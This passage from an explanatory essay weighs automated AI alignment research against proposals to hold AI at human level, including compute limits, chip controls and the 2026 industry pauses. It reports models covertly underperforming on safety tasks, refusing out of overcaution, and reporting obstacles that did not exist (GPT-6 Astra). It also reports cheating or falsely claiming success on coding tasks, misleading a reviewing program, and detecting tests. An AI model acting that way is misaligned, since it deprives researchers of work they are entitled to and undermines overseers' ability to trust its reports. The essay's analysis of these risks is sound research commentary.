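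Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Both companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the papers were bad enough that a fairer process would probably have rejected them too. Opus 4.8 beat experts in Chen and colleagues' study, where it had a score to improve, but in this one it could not tell when its own research was going nowhere.

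Evidence from everyday work at OpenAI falls between the two studies. In September the company reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The figure comes from OpenAI's own AI classifier and doesn't distinguish a quick hint from an intervention that saved the task. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people chose the priorities and judged the results.

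The more recent *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) had a similar result. It examined agents that create new tests for AI systems, which is the part of the work that people did in the study by Chen and colleagues. Human researchers were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas, and the best results came from people and agents working together.

A larger version of the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would be the best test of whether AI can do this work. Experts could grade agents' papers on 30 unpublished alignment questions, mixed with papers by people, without knowing which were which. If the agents' papers did as well as the human ones, it would be hard to doubt the agents' ability, at least on questions that experts know how to grade. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

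### How honest work can mislead

If agents start to write convincing papers, people will need to know whether the papers are right. Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways agents could mislead people without intending to.

One comes from training itself. When developers reward research that reviewers approve of, the model learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, and the remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones they miss. Suppose a model's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes whatever they catch:

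| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | About 1 | About 8 | 18% |

The research has improved, since about nine of the 100 errors remain. But reviewers now miss most of those, and they find so few that they may believe almost none are left.

AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it may detect the test and behave well. A reviewer could check the statistics, rerun the code and get the same clean result. The reviewer wouldn't think to look for this mistake, because a person would be unlikely to make it. The agent's conclusion could be wrong even though it reported exactly what it found.

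Even if every paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose people start by thinking there is an even chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper's test would miss a scheming model half the time. If the misses are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten tests would come out clean whether or not the model was scheming. The same ten results then leave a 9% chance that it is scheming. People have to estimate that 10% by judgement, because they can't work it out from the ten papers.

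Human science has these problems too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after further experiments and a new theory. They could correct this mistake because the wrong theory didn't hurt anyone while they tested it. Alignment researchers may not get this chance if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous model.

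AI reviewers may help, but how much is unclear. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders found. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test of how well agents find hacks, where a system exploits its scoring instead of doing the task properly. Current agents didn't find hacks well enough.

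Developers could also try to train models to be better judges. They might, for example, train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the wrong thing. If developers split a judgement into smaller ones, a long argument can still contain a flaw that nobody can locate, and someone still has to decide how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

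People can test how well they check research by using cases where the right answer is already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would be useful, but the hidden errors may differ from those an AI still makes after training. A better test would also use real papers whose serious mistakes were discovered only later, provided that neither the reviewers nor their AI assistants had already encountered the mistakes. If reviewers reliably found these mistakes without also rejecting sound papers, people would have good reason to trust the reviewers' checks on similar work.

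### Should human-level AI do alignment research at all?

Even supporters of limited AI disagree about whether people could trust its alignment work. Conjecture wants to use human-level systems to speed up alignment research, among other hard problems. Mateusz excludes alignment research from his Bounded AI proposal because developers can limit a system's effects only in areas they understand well. People know roughly what a dangerous drug experiment looks like and have long experience of testing new medicines, but they don't yet know what a good solution to alignment looks like, so they can't say which outputs of alignment research would be harmful.

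The agents in Chen and colleagues' study would probably fall under his exception for work that people can reliably oversee or verify. They had a fixed task and a short training budget, a separate program scored them, and a monitor had to approve their code before it ran. An agent that assessed whether the next model was safe to release would not qualify.

Separating these two jobs is harder than it sounds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine testing involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a strange conversation. If agents make thousands of these judgements, they will influence the final assessment even if a person signs it. A developer who followed Mateusz's rule would have to check a sample of the agents' judgements as well as the results.

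The exclusion also has a serious drawback, since it leaves people to do the slowest and most difficult part of the research without much help. Conjecture could answer that a CoEm's reasoning would be readable, so people could oversee work that they couldn't safely accept from an ordinary model. That would be a good answer if a CoEm existed, but none does. For existing models, Mateusz's position fits the evidence of 2026 better. Agents are already useful on the tasks he would allow, while on the tasks he would exclude, their judgement is weakest and people are least able to check it.

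### Would the systems really try?

The problems so far have involved agents that are doing their best. An agent might also do less than it could on safety research, or misreport what it did.

By 2025, researchers knew that models sometimes deliberately withhold or distort information that matters for their task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found cases of this in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though only in situations they had set up to look for it.

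In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research, and reported no clear attempts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models could often tell the tests from real use by their unusually high stakes.

Models misreport their work often enough to cause practical problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that invented financial figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Neither example is specific to safety research, but an automated researcher would face many tasks that turn out to be impossible.

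Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The most worrying evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on safety research than on similar research into AI's abilities. OpenAI had first noticed the problem in August. Astra had been giving up on solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese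 technology site IT之家.

To measure the effect, OpenAI created pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on AI's abilities. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed almost no difference. OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what might explain the gap:

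| Attempts included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 percentage points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out those where Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out those where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap came from attempts in which Astra had some ethical doubt but never wrote down a decision to do less. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look suspicious out of context, such as helping another model misbehave so that they can study it. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this explanation. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* also reports this increase. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically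 obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that didn't appear in its written reasoning.

In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to secretly hold back in 0.25% of requests for safety research and 0.11% of requests for research on AI capabilities. These rates are low, but they include only cases where the model wrote its decision down.

Covert underperformance would be harmful whatever the motive. If a model gives up on a safety method without reporting it, researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. If models do 40% less work on safety tasks than on comparable ones, as Astra did in the paired test, a company that automates all its research will fall further behind on safety even if it divides the models' time equally.

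Developers can repeat OpenAI's paired test on every new model and give it safety problems that people or older models have already solved. If a model fails at these but solves equally hard problems in other fields, it is not making a proper effort on the safety problems. Equal results would be weaker evidence that it is trying, because a model that recognised the test could work equally hard on both versions. To be confident that a model is trying, people would also need to understand how its internal workings determine how much effort it makes.

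## Who would choose the slower path?

A company with a trustworthy human-level system would still have to hold it at that level while competitors sold something stronger. Its alignment tax is unusual because it grows each time a rival improves, whereas an extra month of testing delays a developer only once and still lets it sell the strongest model on the market afterwards.

A lower price may not make up for a bounded system finishing fewer jobs. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 jobs and pays a person $20 for each one its AI can't finish. An ordinary model costs $1 a job and finishes 90, so the firm spends $300. If a bounded system is free but finishes only 60, the firm spends $800 on people to do the rest.

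Conjecture argued that the safer system would also be the better product, because the economy already runs on human thinking and institutions could fit a CoEm into their existing procedures and audit its work. The argument is plausible for a bank that has to explain its decisions to a regulator. But it supports readable software in general, and a competitor could combine the same readable design with a stronger model.

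Conjecture's slower route also had a late start. One reader said in 2023 that they would have liked the project much more seven years earlier. The human genome comparison doesn't address this objection, because the latecomer there had a faster method. The same reader also thought a small company does more good by making parts that others can add to their own systems, since cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. Someone replied that such all-or-nothing projects are worth trying because few people attempt them. That is a fair reason to fund the research, but it doesn't explain why anyone would use the result.

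### Trading prosperity for a promise

In his April 2023 podcast interview, Connor Leahy said that if he had a secure CoEm that nobody had stolen, he would use it to create enormous economic value and trade with everybody. He would offer people whatever they wanted in return for agreeing not to build AGI. Conjecture would partner with one or more national governments to keep the system secure, and work closely with politicians, the military and the intelligence services.

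Other developers would accept this trade only if Conjecture could offer them more than they expected to gain from AGI. That would be difficult with a system limited to human ability, unless Conjecture reached that level well before anyone else. Conjecture would also have to check that its customers kept their promise, because a country could take the benefits and build AGI in secret. Its partner governments might be able to inspect other countries' data centres, but if they had that much power, they could probably enforce a ban on AGI without offering a CoEm in return.

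One reader liked the research but not the plan for using it. They objected that Conjecture was presenting itself as the good people with the good AI, much as OpenAI and others had done. Outsiders, they argued, couldn't distinguish a system locked away for safety from any other company's secret model, and would have to trust that it was safe. They also thought the mere existence of a working new design would lead others to copy it, perhaps without its limits.

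Conjecture could answer the complaint about trust by letting independent inspectors examine the system, which should be easier with a readable design. Copying is a harder problem, because Leahy himself expected a CoEm's limits to be easy to remove. Keeping the design secret would delay copying but also make Conjecture's claims harder to check.

Another reader asked whether Conjecture expected users to prefer a CoEm and, if not, whether it was relying on lawmakers to ban AI built the usual way. By December 2024, Conjecture had come close to saying it was relying on lawmakers. It wrote that its roadmap assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and it recommended a plan called *A Narrow Path* for the policy. Leahy's move to ControlAI in 2026 is consistent with that position.

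### Aguirre's gates

A limit that applied to every developer would remove most of the alignment tax, since no rival could legally sell a stronger system. One of Conjecture's readers thought lawmakers could state the limit simply, as a rule that an AI "can't do anything that you couldn't pay an employee to do". But a rich company can pay a million employees at once, so the law would also have to limit how fast AI systems run and how many a company can use.

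In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a much more detailed proposal. He grants that human-level AI might be manageable, since society already more or less manages many clever people. But he doesn't expect AI to stay at that level on its own, because companies will compete to improve it and it will be able to improve itself.

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His rules depend on which of these a system lacks:

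| System | What it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, with no extra liability |
| Limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Reduced liability |
| Adviser that can't act by itself | Autonomy | Reduced liability |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict liability, and no development without strong guarantees of safety and control |
| Superintelligence | Nothing | Prohibited |

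He would allow general systems "at human but not superhuman level". He would also allow systems that combine AI models with ordinary software, provided people could follow what the parts were doing and no single part came close to AGI. Conjecture's library of small programs would probably qualify. An automated researcher that matched top human experts and worked for weeks without supervision would have all three properties, so OpenAI's plan would face the strictest rules.

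In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says that a guarantee should consist of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. He acknowledges that giving up AGI would delay cures for disease, which he considers a real loss. He thinks people could still get most of what they want from less dangerous AI, and could build AGI later if someone found a safe way.

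### Limits built into chips

Aguirre would limit computing power to prevent superintelligence. A developer could use at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model, and a running system could perform at most 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies would have to report their use once it reached one-hundredth of either limit.

The chips themselves would help enforce the limits. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key, which it could use to prove its identity. A regulator, or a company acting for one, could then control it in several ways:

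- **Permits:** The chip performs a set amount of computation and stops unless it receives permission to continue.
- **Connections:** The chip exchanges data only with chips on an approved list, so nobody can secretly join thousands of them into a larger cluster.
- **Location:** The regulator sends a message and times the reply. If it arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because light can't travel further than that and back in the time.

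*Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Aguirre thinks far less would be enough, because one company makes the machines that print advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips. His argument is convincing for ordinary companies but weaker for a hostile government, which could spend years trying to break the locks on chips it already owned.

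But the limits would not hold AI at human level. Aguirre set the training limit above the amount of computation used for any model that existed in March 2025. The running limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, is also generous. A model that uses a trillion of its connections at a time needs about two trillion operations per token, so it could produce 50 million tokens per second, roughly as much language as 15 million people talking at once.

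Aguirre recognises that a limit on computing power is unlikely to stop a dangerous AGI unless the limit is very low, so he relies on liability and licences for systems below it. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if nobody can prove negligence. Executives could also be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and a judge could order a company to stop a dangerous project.

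Better methods would also weaken the limits. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, a developer could get the results of 10²⁷ operations from about 10²⁵ after five years, and 10²⁵ is the level at which reporting begins. The agency in charge could lower the limit to compensate, as an appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes. But each reduction would affect smaller and cheaper computers, so the plan is mainly a temporary measure.

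### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, the plan Conjecture recommends, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the first of its three phases, countries would pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control. They would then build an international system that could survive rivalry between governments. In the last phase, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and ways to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

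The first phase has four conditions. Developers could not use AI to improve AI, could not build AI that could break out of its environment, and could not build unbounded AI. They would also have to limit general intelligence so that no system could reach superhuman level at general tasks. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a legal limit at human level. It would also help a company like Conjecture, because customers would need bounded systems and developers would need ways to prove that theirs were bounded.

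The ban on using AI to improve AI could cause problems for the other human-level schemes. Taken literally, it would prohibit the Anthropic experiments in which agents trained smaller models to behave better, and most of what an automated alignment researcher would do. A human-level system might still work on theory or check proofs. People would have to do much of the experimental research, though twenty years would give them far more time for it than they have now.

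Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. *A Narrow Path* would send all of the most advanced AI development through a single international body, whereas his rules could begin with national laws. One critic of *A Narrow Path* similarly thought its conditions would be costly and the measures needed to meet them unpopular.

### How close governments and companies came in 2026

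Slowing AI down became much more respectable in 2026. In July, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman agreed, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports.

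Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't limit superintelligence despite its name. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord consists of voluntary commitments on safety practices, and that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

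Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to make future models more capable.

These sacrifices are real but small. If time horizons keep doubling about every four months, a six-week delay is roughly a third of one doubling. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors don't mind a short delay, because a broker had also recommended the shares that day.

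Amodei wants a much stronger US law. It would require companies to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, and would let a regulator block a release. It would also slow AI self-improvement, at first by making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. The law would limit how fast the most powerful models advance, either by restricting computing power or by prohibiting models above a certain level of ability unless they have suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method and would leave the exact levels to the authorities.

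Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a ceiling on how much smarter than people AI can become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. This is a big change from 2023, when both men called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult". But their ceiling would be above human level and rise as safety methods improved.

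OpenAI suggests tracking how intelligent models are becoming with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki admits that companies calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't show where human level is, so it would not be enough to enforce a limit defined relative to people.

None of the 2026 measures would by itself hold AI at human level:

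| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Would it hold AI at human level? |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Governments and an international body | Yes, for general ability |
| Aguirre's plan | Governments, using chips, courts and licences | In part, because stronger general systems would need guarantees or lack autonomy |
| White House accord | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No |
| Anthropic's delays | Anthropic | No |
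| Amodei's proposed law | A US regulator | Only if the regulator set the limit there |
| OpenAI's ceiling | Not specified | No |

Amodei's proposed law is the most likely of these to lead to a human-level limit, because it would give a regulator the power to set one. The proposal doesn't currently include such a limit, and Congress would have to pass it. Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. UA.News notes that the proposal doesn't specify how powerful a developer's models must be before the rules apply, and that threshold will determine whether start-ups have to follow them.

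Companies would find it hard to agree on a limit without a law. OpenAI said that its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. But a court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.
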